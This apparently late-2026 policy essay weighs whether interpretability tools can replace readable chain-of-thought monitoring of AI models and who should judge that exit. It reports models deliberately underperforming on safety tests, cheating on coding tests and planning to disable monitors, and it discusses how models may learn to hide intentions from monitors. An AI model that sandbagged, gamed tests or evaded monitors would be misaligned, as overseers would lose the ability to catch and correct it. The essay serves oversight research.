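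Natural language autoencoders also work at this scale and have been tested on models up to Opus 4.6. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built three auditing tests for them: finding knowledge a model has not stated, telling whether a hint misled it, and catching a fabrication it did not admit. They improved the results by letting the tool use several layers and token positions together, and also reduced its false claims. All the scores rose early in training, but longer training could make some of the auditing scores worse. Reconstructing the activations more accurately doesn't guarantee better audits, so a developer should use auditing results to decide when to stop training such a tool.

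### Turning "similar insight" into a test

Evan Hubinger's test asks whether a company's tools together catch enough sabotage. "Similar insight" requires a comparison with the text that the company wants to give up. For each important kind of misbehaviour, let *C* be the share of cases that a monitor catches using readable reasoning and actions. Let *T* be the share it catches using the interpretability tool and actions. The company then has to show that

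*T* ≥ *C* − *d* and *T* ≥ *m*,

where *d* is the largest loss anyone is prepared to accept and *m* is a minimum catch rate.

The minimum matters because text is already a poor guide to some misbehaviour, such as GPT-6 Astra's deliberate failures on dangerous-knowledge questions. A tool that did equally badly would match the text but give no basis for trusting the model. *C* should come from the company's best recent model with readable reasoning. Otherwise, the company could let its models' written reasoning get worse until a mediocre tool matched it.

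Interpretability tools and text monitors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. In an invented example, a model does 100,000 tasks a day and misbehaves in 20. An interpretability tool that catches 90 percent of the bad tasks with a 5 percent false-alarm rate finds 18 of them but raises about 5,000 false alarms. A text monitor that catches 80 percent with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate finds 16 and raises about 100. A team that can check only 200 alerts a day would do better with the text monitor, despite its lower catch rate. An AUROC score isn't enough to choose between them, because it averages over every possible false-alarm rate, including many too high for any company to accept.

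The test should also use kinds of misbehaviour that weren't used to build the tool. New questions are only a first step. In the August study, the latent models' monitors did much worse on new common-sense questions, even though the task was still to detect reliance on the same sort of hint. A stricter test would, for example, train the tool on hint-following and cheating, then test it on sabotage planted by a team that has never seen the tool.

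The test also has to use a model of the same size and design as the one the company will deploy, because the same method can have different effects even within one model family. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of the activations that their lens reads, three larger Claude models wrote about experience in a more detached way, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed.

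Lastly, a company should repeat the test after any training that might weaken the tool. If developers reward a model for producing activations that look harmless, it may learn to misbehave without the tool detecting it, just as a model can learn to keep bad intentions out of its text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites work showing that probes are vulnerable to this, and leaves open whether reinforcement learning would hide the signals the paper itself found.

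Training on text alone can also change what a tool finds. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens readings, even without interruptions. In a test about admitting to an invented bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the parts of the activations linked to the new words, the score rose back to 0.22. The lens had therefore picked up a real change in the model, which produced most of the improvement in behaviour. Other training might improve only the readings, and the company would need fresh cases of known misbehaviour to tell the difference.

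The number of cases needed is manageable. If both monitors catch the same share, about 90 percent, roughly 200 cases per monitor are enough to rule out a shortfall of more than five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. But a company needs that many for every kind of misbehaviour, and realistic examples of the most serious kinds are hard to make.

### An equal average with unequal failures

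In this example with invented numbers, a company tests both monitors, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, on 1,000 cases of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Cases | Caught using the text | Caught using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a leaked answer | 500 | 400 (80%) | 450 (90%) |
| Cheating on coding tests | 300 | 240 (80%) | 255 (85%) |
| Failing a test on purpose | 150 | 120 (80%) | 90 (60%) |
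| Planning to disable a monitor | 50 | 45 (90%) | 10 (20%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 805 (80.5%) | 805 (80.5%) |

The interpretability tool misses 40 of the 50 plans to disable a monitor, while the text monitor misses five. Their average performance is still the same because most of the test consists of simple misbehaviour, which the tool detects best.

Interpretability tools may plausibly work better on simple cases, such as reliance on a leaked answer, than on plans. Reliance on a leaked answer may leave a strong signal at one point in the activations, which a probe is well suited to detect. A plan has several steps whose meaning depends on how they fit together, and a list of single words or one probe score may not capture that. Simple cases are also the easiest to produce in large numbers, so they tend to dominate the data researchers use to build and test a tool.

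The company should not replace the text with this tool, but it might gain a lot by using both. Of the 150 deliberate failures, the text monitor misses 30. If the two monitors' mistakes are independent, the tool will catch 60 percent of those, bringing the total caught to 138. If the tool catches only failures that the text monitor already catches, the total stays at 120. The company therefore needs to know which failures each monitor misses as well as how many. It also has to set the combined false-alarm rate fairly, since two monitors with false-alarm rates of 1 percent each could together flag almost 2 percent of innocent tasks.

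### Losing the reference

Researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether a tool works, and readable reasoning often provides it. Fang and Marks decoded the cipher without using the plain text, but they needed that text to measure the decoding's accuracy. SIM-CoT's decoder depends on written reasoning even more, because it was trained on hidden states that were each paired with a written step. A developer who moves to a model that has never reasoned in words may have no such steps for training a decoder or checking its output.

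Without readable reasoning, researchers would still have some ways to check interpretability tools. They could compare runs with and without a hint, plant known flaws in a model, or give it tasks whose results reveal cheating. All of these start with something the researchers chose to look for. They would lose a second account of the model's reasoning in ordinary use, which sometimes reveals problems nobody had thought of. If a natural language autoencoder's output then described a model as worried about its deadline, nobody could check the claim by reading the model's own words.

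A tool could also become inaccurate without anyone noticing. Suppose a company validates its tool on one model that writes its reasoning, then releases two latent models. If the tool raises half as many alerts on the second latent model as on the first, either the model has improved or the tool has stopped working. If the models wrote their reasoning, staff could read a sample to see which was more likely.

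Korbak and colleagues already favoured several layers of monitoring. Running the text monitor and the interpretability tool together for a while would also let a company estimate how much the tool misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff investigate every alert and discard the false alarms. The text monitor has found 60 real cases of misbehaviour and the tool has found 50. Both found 40 of the same cases, so together they have found 70. The tool caught 40 of the text monitor's 60 cases, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all misbehaviour, its 50 cases imply a total of 75, so about five escaped both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

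The estimate is valid only if the two monitors miss cases independently. A model that carefully hides a plan might hide it from both, and the true number of missed cases would then be higher than the estimate. Even so, the estimate gives the company more information than either monitor could alone, and the company can't calculate it without readable reasoning.

Running the tool alongside written reasoning has a more serious limitation. A model that writes out its reasoning does less of it internally, so the tool's task is easier than it would be without the written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they suppressed the part of the activations that their lens reads, the model's performance on school maths problems fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly. A trial should therefore include the same problems with written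 reasoning switched off. The written runs show the kind of reasoning the problems call for, although the model may solve them differently when it doesn't write out its steps.

A company could also keep some readable reasoning permanently. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* suggests designs that mix written and latent reasoning, or that reserve some hidden states for monitoring and train them directly for it. A mixed design would keep a reference, at least for the written parts. Reserved states seem riskier, since the model might learn to produce reassuring content there while doing its actual reasoning in other hidden states.

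### How far the published tools get

None of the published results amounts to a pass.

| Tool | Comparison with a text monitor | Performance on unfamiliar cases | Size of model | After training that might weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on latent models | Yes, but by AUROC | Good on new maths, poor on new common-sense questions | 1 billion parameters | Untested |
| Logit lens on the cipher model | Compared with the true text | One simple cipher and no misbehaviour | 70 billion parameters | Untested |
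| Jacobian lens | No matched catch rates | Signs of several kinds of misbehaviour | Large Claude models | In the model that cheated on coding tasks, safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it |

The weaker signal after safety training is ambiguous, because the training had also made the model behave better in some situations. Natural language autoencoders belong near the Jacobian lens. They work on large models and give fuller descriptions, but those descriptions include false claims, a serious problem for a tool that would have to replace the written reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims. Their auditing tests are a better guide to whether the tool could serve as a replacement than a measure of how accurately it reproduces activations.

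The main gap in the evidence is that the direct comparison of written and latent reasoning used a tiny model, while the work on large models did not compare catch rates. A leading developer could close much of this gap now without building a latent model. It could give one team a frontier model's written reasoning and another team only the model's activations, plant the same misbehaviour for both, and compare what they catch at the same false-alarm rate. If the team with activations did much worse, the developer would know that its tools were not ready. If that team did equally well, the developer would have good reason to try the tools on a latent prototype, where the reasoning may look quite different.

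Until a tool has passed testing on such a prototype, a developer can use it to strengthen oversight but not to justify giving up readable text. Deliberate underperformance is a good place to start, because Astra's text and actions reveal so little about it that even a moderately accurate tool would help.

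## Who should judge that an exit condition is met

Somebody has to decide whether an interpretability tool has passed its trial, whether a decline in monitorability is beyond repair, or whether a rival's lead justifies looser terms. Each of these decisions requires judgment beyond a test score. The judge of an interpretability trial, for example, has to decide which kinds of misbehaviour matter, whether the planted cases were realistic, and how large a loss to accept. The candidates for this role differ in what they know and in whether they can refuse to declare a condition met.

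| Judge | Knowledge | Access | Incentives | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model and its training best | Complete | Wants to use what it has built | Complete, over its own models |
| Outside evaluators | Know testing well, the model less well | Whatever the developer agrees to | Want to be invited back, but also to be believed | None, beyond publishing or walking away |
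| A body of competing developers | Understands the technology well | Little access to members' unreleased work | Members gain by holding back a rival, or by agreeing on a lax rule for everyone | Whatever the members agree to |
| A public authority | Varies, with a few expert institutes | Whatever the law requires or developers offer | Answers to the public and to politicians, who may want faster development | Binding, if a law grants it |

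### The developer's own staff

Any good judge of whether an exit condition is met would need evidence from the developer's staff, who often see a problem first. OpenAI's researchers noticed during ordinary work that GPT-6 Astra was underperforming on safety research, which an outsider testing the finished model could easily have missed. OpenAI also measured and published the jump in Astra's ability to control its chain of thought.

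A developer that judges whether its own exit condition is met has a conflict of interest, because it is also the party seeking release from the commitment. OpenAI (2025) accepted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* that outside assessments help validate a company's safety claims and protect it against blind spots. A year later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the weaker chain-of-thought monitoring that thezvi described. The decision may have been right, but nobody outside the company had a say in it.

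Staff who disagree can act as a check on such decisions if they can safely speak up. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety department: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first and second on the 2025 position paper, and Jasmine Wang. According to Balesni, all three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring of AI reasoning.

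According to Understanding AI, the three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said OpenAI fired him for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. He said the company gave no other reason and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

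OpenAI said it fired Wang for accessing an executive's email. Wang says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three disputed this in an open letter, and OpenAI's research leaders then accused them of a significant breach of trust. The leaders denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company actively encouraged internal discussion of such concerns. Korbak believes that his warnings about monitorability were the real reason. The three researchers also mentioned rumours inside OpenAI that they had told The Information about Astra's architecture,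 and denied having done so.

These statements don't settle who is right. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's denial is weak evidence either way. The researchers also have reasons to prefer an explanation that reflects well on them. Three disputed dismissals at one company don't prove that OpenAI punishes people for defending monitorability, and they are even weaker evidence about internal judges elsewhere.

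Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, internal judges work for an employer that can dismiss them, and their colleagues then have to guess why. An engineer deciding whether to call a profitable new architecture unmonitorable will have that in mind. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous reporting line and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the California Attorney General's Office. These protections help an employee who has seen the company break a law more than one who reports falling monitorability, which may not be illegal.

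The dismissals also affect outside judges, who depend on staff to tell them what to look for. Two of the three researchers say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside organisations. If other employees conclude that talking to evaluators is risky, the evaluators will learn less, whatever their contracts allow.

### Redwood's plan for checking the developer

Redwood Research published its proposal for tracking monitorability on 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Under the proposal, the developer makes the decisions, outsiders check the evidence, and the public gets enough information to argue about the result. Redwood asks for regular reports on architecture, regular evidence about monitorability, and a published policy.

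Redwood Research wants companies' architecture reports, which a third party would verify, to give the opaque serial depth of typical near-frontier models and of the deepest one in real use. An average would not be enough, because if nine models have the same depth as GPT-4 and a tenth is 20 times as deep, the average is only 2.9 times GPT-4's depth.

Measured depth can miss communication between agents that nobody can read, because it may barely rise when one agent passes some of its stored internal numbers to another. Redwood therefore also wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in this way or keep shared memories in a form that people can't read.

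For the second part, outside experts would regularly review the company's stress tests of monitorability. They would check the company's description of the results for accuracy, run further experiments, and publish their findings.

Some of these tests would use misbehaviour the company had found in real use. Researchers would check whether the chain of thought stated the decision to misbehave and the plan, paying most attention to the largest step the model left unwritten. They would also check how obvious the misbehaviour was to a weaker, trusted monitor. They could then train the model to hide some of these cases and test whether it had learned to hide others. This would help someone judging an exit see whether a small amount of concealment is likely to spread.

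The published policy would state in advance what evidence is needed to approve a new architecture, and the company would have to publish any later changes to the policy. The company would also disclose roughly how much of its research computing power and how many researchers it devotes to these architectures, which would give outsiders some warning before a model appears.

Because the policy comes first and the reviews cover internal prototypes, a reviewer would only have to decide whether a prototype met the standard the company had already published. That question usually has an answer, whereas reviewers could argue endlessly about whether an architecture is safe enough.

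However, the plan has no judge with the power to refuse. A company could publish a lax policy, meet it, and receive an accurate report that it complied. Redwood's suggestion that staff interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough to verify depth is also less convincing since the October dismissals. Interviews can still work, but the evaluators would have to choose whom they interview, and employees would need protection when they answer.

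### The embedded assessments

Outside evaluators have usually worked on terms set by the developer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it read the model's raw chain of thought. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published.

External evaluators have also tended to arrive late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing only the finished model misses a lot, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Late testing is an even bigger problem for an exit from legible reasoning, because the company chooses the architecture before training starts.

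In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on the 12th Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
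| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Monitor and debug training runs by reading models' internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

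OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a broader METR assessment of its monitors, but OpenAI and METR have not settled the scope. Goodfire's role is the least like a judge's. thezvi compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

Apollo Research's task comes closest to judging an exit condition. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make confidently to continue developing frontier models safely: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that models never attempted it during internal use, and that a monitor would detect the reasoning behind it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also from Apollo, applies these claims to OpenAI. Apollo plans one public report on what training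 rewards and another on the other three claims.

If the second report found that monitors would miss subversive reasoning, Apollo would conclude that OpenAI could not safely go on as before. A developer that wanted to give up readable text could cite the same finding as proof that the text no longer worked. A favourable finding would cover only particular models over an agreed period, so it could not clear the next architecture. Whoever judges an exit therefore has to decide in advance what each possible finding would permit.

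Apollo will have substantial access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and data, along with reinforcement learning results and the available reasoning traces and rewards, and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them.

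OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

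The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are similar, with some useful additions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. It can read raw chains of thought, including those of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, and it will report which of its requests for more access OpenAI refused. However, OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's unreleased models.

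Because of this last restriction, the public would not see the evidence until the decision to exit was hard to reverse, since a decision to adopt a less readable architecture concerns an unreleased model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings in full. The committee is supposed to be independent of the company's management, but its members still belong to the organisation that wants the exit.

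Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

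METR's assessment is also narrower than METR wanted, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI. In October, METR had written that outside investigators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

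OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September.

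The agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, and OpenAI has not said when it will fulfill it. But they give outsiders more than they usually get. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had already ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers.

The longer stays should help too. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six people working for four months can check far more themselves.

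Access does not give an evaluator authority over a company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on those decisions. The terms Transluce describes don't give it the power to delay a release or stop a training run. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the first thing a judge of an exit condition would have to check.

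### Rivals as judges

Competing developers understand the technology better than almost anyone else outside the company, and they have tested one another before. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results in parallel.

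Those models were already public, though. A rival judging whether an exit condition is met would need to examine an unreleased architecture, and a company will not want to show its best ideas to the people most able to copy them. An intermediary can avoid some of this problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after each company had approved what non-public information could appear in it. The exercise covers companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is imminent.

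An intermediary can protect members' secrets, but the members would still have a commercial stake in the decision. If a company applied to use a cheaper architecture, its rivals would have a commercial reason to refuse even if the company's oversight was excellent. If all the members wanted that architecture, they could agree that the condition had been met and drop the commitment together. No member would have much reason to object, since none would lose ground to the others. A joint refusal could also raise questions under competition law, because companies would be deciding which products a rival may build.

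A body of developers would be better suited to choosing common tests and baselines, particularly before its members know whose model those tests will favour, and to noticing when one member's results look odd. Many people inside these companies seem to want a government involved in anything stronger. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, had asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary.

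### What a public authority learns

The EU's AI Office already receives regular information about AI models under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that have signed the code, including OpenAI, must send the office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report covers evaluations, safeguards and any reports by external evaluators. For every relevant evaluation, it must also include five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

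TNW presents this as a formal version of the reporting that the 2025 position paper requested, but that seems to overstate the similarity. As TNW describes it, the AI Office would see a monitorability result if the developer had run the test as one of its relevant evaluations, but TNW mentions no separate duty to report on readable reasoning or a change of architecture. It also does not say that the samples must include the chain of thought, without which a reader would see the model's answer but could not judge how informative the reasoning had been.

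Five samples are also too few to measure a rare problem. If a model hides its reasoning in 1 percent of runs, five random samples have only about a 5 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including such a run. Even at 10 percent of runs, the chance is only about 41 percent. An official can use the samples to see what a test looked like and whether its grading was sensible, but they can't replace access to the full results.

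A report due by market introduction also comes too late for a ruling on an exit. The developer would need to report to the AI Office before the main training run and include results from prototypes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code and California's law on frontier AI, includes loss of control among the risks the company manages. An authority could build on that, but a description of how a company manages a risk does not give anyone outside the company a decision to make.

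Public bodies can have excellent testers and still lack evidence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The institute had the expertise, but the public still had to rely on OpenAI's statement that its own testing campaigns had confirmed the safeguards.

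Authorities with stronger powers mostly use them after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a court agreed, it could make carelessness expensive, and the threat of a lawsuit may make companies more careful in advance. But courts are poorly suited to deciding whether a prototype's monitor catches enough sabotage, and by the time a case reached court, the model would be in use.

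A public authority also has its own interests. A government that wants its companies to win a race may press officials to approve every exit, while a government facing public anger may refuse a justified exit. Still, of the four, only a public authority can bind a company that disagrees with it.

### The cost of a wrong decision

If the judge keeps the commitment after the exit condition has been met, the company accepts the drawbacks of readable reasoning that it could safely do without. If the judge ends the commitment before the condition has been met, the company runs models whose misbehaviour it may no longer notice.

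Let *p* be the probability that the condition has really been met, *K* the cost of wrongly keeping the commitment and *E* the cost of wrongly ending it. Ending it has the lower expected cost only if

(1 − *p*) × *E* < *p* × *K*, or *p* > *E* / (*E* + *K*).

If wrongly ending the commitment is 20 times as bad as keeping it needlessly until the next review, the judge should be more than 95 percent confident that the exit condition is met before allowing an exit. If the two mistakes were equally bad, 50 percent would be enough. These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to think that wrongly ending the commitment is usually the worse mistake.

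A needless delay is easy to reverse, because the judge can approve the exit six months later. A wrong exit can last for several generations of models if the company has rebuilt its training around a new architecture. The exit also removes the readable reasoning that researchers would use to check whether the replacement works, and it gives competitors a reason to follow.

People are also more likely to notice a needless delay than a wrong exit. The company sees the costs of a delay every day and has good reason to complain, so a judge who leans towards keeping the commitment will hear about the error. After a wrong exit, the evidence of the mistake may be in reasoning that nobody can read any more, so a judge who leans towards exiting might not learn of the error until there is an accident.

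The argument has limits. Delays add up, so if getting better evidence would take five reviews, the harm from waiting rises from 1 to 5 and the required confidence falls from 95 to 80 percent. Keeping the commitment can also do irreversible harm, for example if a careful company loses its place to a careless one, or if a rule against training on the reasoning blocks a method that would have made models safer. And if monitors can learn nothing from the text, *E* is small because there is little left to lose. But these are all factual claims, and the developer usually has the evidence.

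Whoever wants to relax the commitment should have to show that the exit condition is met, and larger changes should require stronger evidence. Wrongly allowing a second pass through a model's layers might be only twice as bad as wrongly refusing it, in which case approval would require about 67 percent confidence that the condition is met. Dropping readable reasoning altogether would require far more. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired took a stricter position in their open letter, arguing that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. That would rule out even a small, well-tested loss of monitorability, which is reasonable while nobody outside the companies can check the size of the loss.

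### Who should have a veto

Giving each of several judges a veto makes wrong exits rarer but also blocks more sound ones. The table is based on three assumptions: half of all proposed exits are sound, each judge is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the judges' mistakes are independent. As before, a wrong exit counts as 20 units of harm and a wrong refusal as 1.

| Judges who must all agree | Unsound exits approved | Sound exits refused | Average cost per proposal |
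|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 2.1 |
| Two | 4% | 36% | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.8% | 49% | 0.32 |

The second veto provides most of the benefit. The third prevents few further mistakes and blocks about half of the sound proposals, which could deter companies from ever joining.

The assumption that judges make mistakes independently is doubtful. Suppose a judge's rate of wrong approvals is 20 percent, and half of those happen because the developer left something out of the evidence. Other judges who see the same evidence will make those mistakes too, so adding judges can't bring the rate below 10 percent. Letting one outside evaluator choose which transcripts to read and which employees to question would do more good than adding two who see only what the developer has selected.

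The developer should apply for an exit and supply the evidence, but two other bodies should have to approve it. One should be an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models, which would check the evidence and could block the application. The other should be a public authority with the same power to block, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for access may hesitate to use its veto. Competing developers should help write the tests and should see the reasons for a decision, but they should not vote on a rival's application.

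No authority today has the power to decide whether a company may abandon readable reasoning. Until one does, a company could give its outside evaluator a contractual veto over architecture changes and promise to publish any use of it. The company could still break the contract, but it would have to do so openly. The evaluator should have to give reasons and decide within a fixed time. Otherwise it could block an exit by never answering, which is more power than the argument about costs justifies.

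## Expiry dates, triggers and defaults

Even a good judge can be late, short of evidence or deadlocked. The default, which is whatever happens under the commitment if nobody acts, determines what the developer may do in the meantime.

### Four kinds of exit clause

A sunset clause ends a commitment on a set date unless the parties renew it. The US federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it. With a sunset clause, a company that would refuse an open-ended promise of readable reasoning may accept one that lasts three years. But the clause leaves the work of renegotiating to those who want to keep the commitment, since a company that wants to leave only has to wait. The commitment may also lapse just as hidden reasoning becomes dangerous, because the date doesn't depend on the evidence.

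If the parties set a review date without an expiry date, they have to reconsider the commitment, but it stays in force until they agree to change it. An outdated rule may then remain in force because the parties can't agree on a replacement.

A trigger tied to evidence lets a company leave the commitment once someone has demonstrated a stated fact, for example that an interpretability tool catches as much misbehaviour as a monitor reading the model's reasoning. The commitment holds until then, so a company that wants to leave has a reason to fund the research. Such a trigger is hard to draft, because a company can claim to have met a vague one whenever it likes, while one too demanding for any tool to meet makes the commitment permanent in practice.

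A trigger tied to rivals' conduct can release a company from its commitment automatically or only let it apply for release. If release is automatic, one company's defection frees all the others without anyone deciding whether that is wise. Companies also need to know what the rival has done. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, so under an automatic clause its competitors might have released themselves on the basis of a news report.

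| Exit clause | If nobody acts | Once a company has invested in a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | The commitment ends | The parties can revive it, but the company now has a reason to refuse |
| Review date | The commitment continues | The parties can withdraw a relaxation, but the company will resist |
| Evidence trigger | The commitment continues | The company can return if it has to keep testing and has kept a readable model |
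| Rival trigger, automatic | The commitment ends when a rival defects | The rival's return does not undo the investment |
| Rival trigger, by application | The commitment continues | A temporary release can expire for new training runs |

No wording of the commitment can make an exit fully reversible. A company that has rebuilt its training around hidden reasoning will have lost staff, software and data suited to readable models. It can lose less by continuing to develop a small readable model. Suppose, for illustration, that returning to readable reasoning takes 12 months from scratch but three months with such a model, and that the replacement for readable reasoning has a 20 percent chance of failing. Keeping the model then saves an average of 0.2 × (12 − 3), or 1.8 months. The commitment should require the company to keep a readable model, because the company might otherwise decide that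 this saving isn't worth the expense. If the replacement fails, the company will be tempted to keep using a model it can't oversee until it has a readable one again, and most of the harm from that would fall on other people.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have already made conditional promises. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not provide them.

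Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead has recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports with provisions for external review. The policy's commitments related to competitors are in an appendix. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

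Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research (policy passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings over more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

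A critic in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change massive, because Anthropic could have said from the start that its promise depended on others making equivalent ones. This is mostly fair, although a footnote in the earlier policy did include a partial exception. Anthropic said there that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but that it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Few readers would have understood from this footnote that the main promise depended on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors.

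The revision reversed the default. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, whereas the new one allows it to continue if it doesn't have a significant lead.

A commitment to legible reasoning with the same condition would protect very little. At most one company can be significantly ahead of all the others, so if every company adopted the condition, it would bind at most one of them, and none in a close race. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it better supports a limited relaxation, or a promise that takes effect once enough others have joined, than a promise that applies only to the leader.

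The change also shows that a company that fails to meet an exit condition can get around it by rewriting the policy. A commitment therefore needs a rule for amendments that is at least as strict as its rule for exits.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a narrower clause. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI says it could adjust its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with high-risk capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

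If OpenAI does nothing, its safeguards stay as they were, which is a better default than an automatic release. The public acknowledgement also matters because other companies and governments would learn that a safeguard had weakened and could respond.

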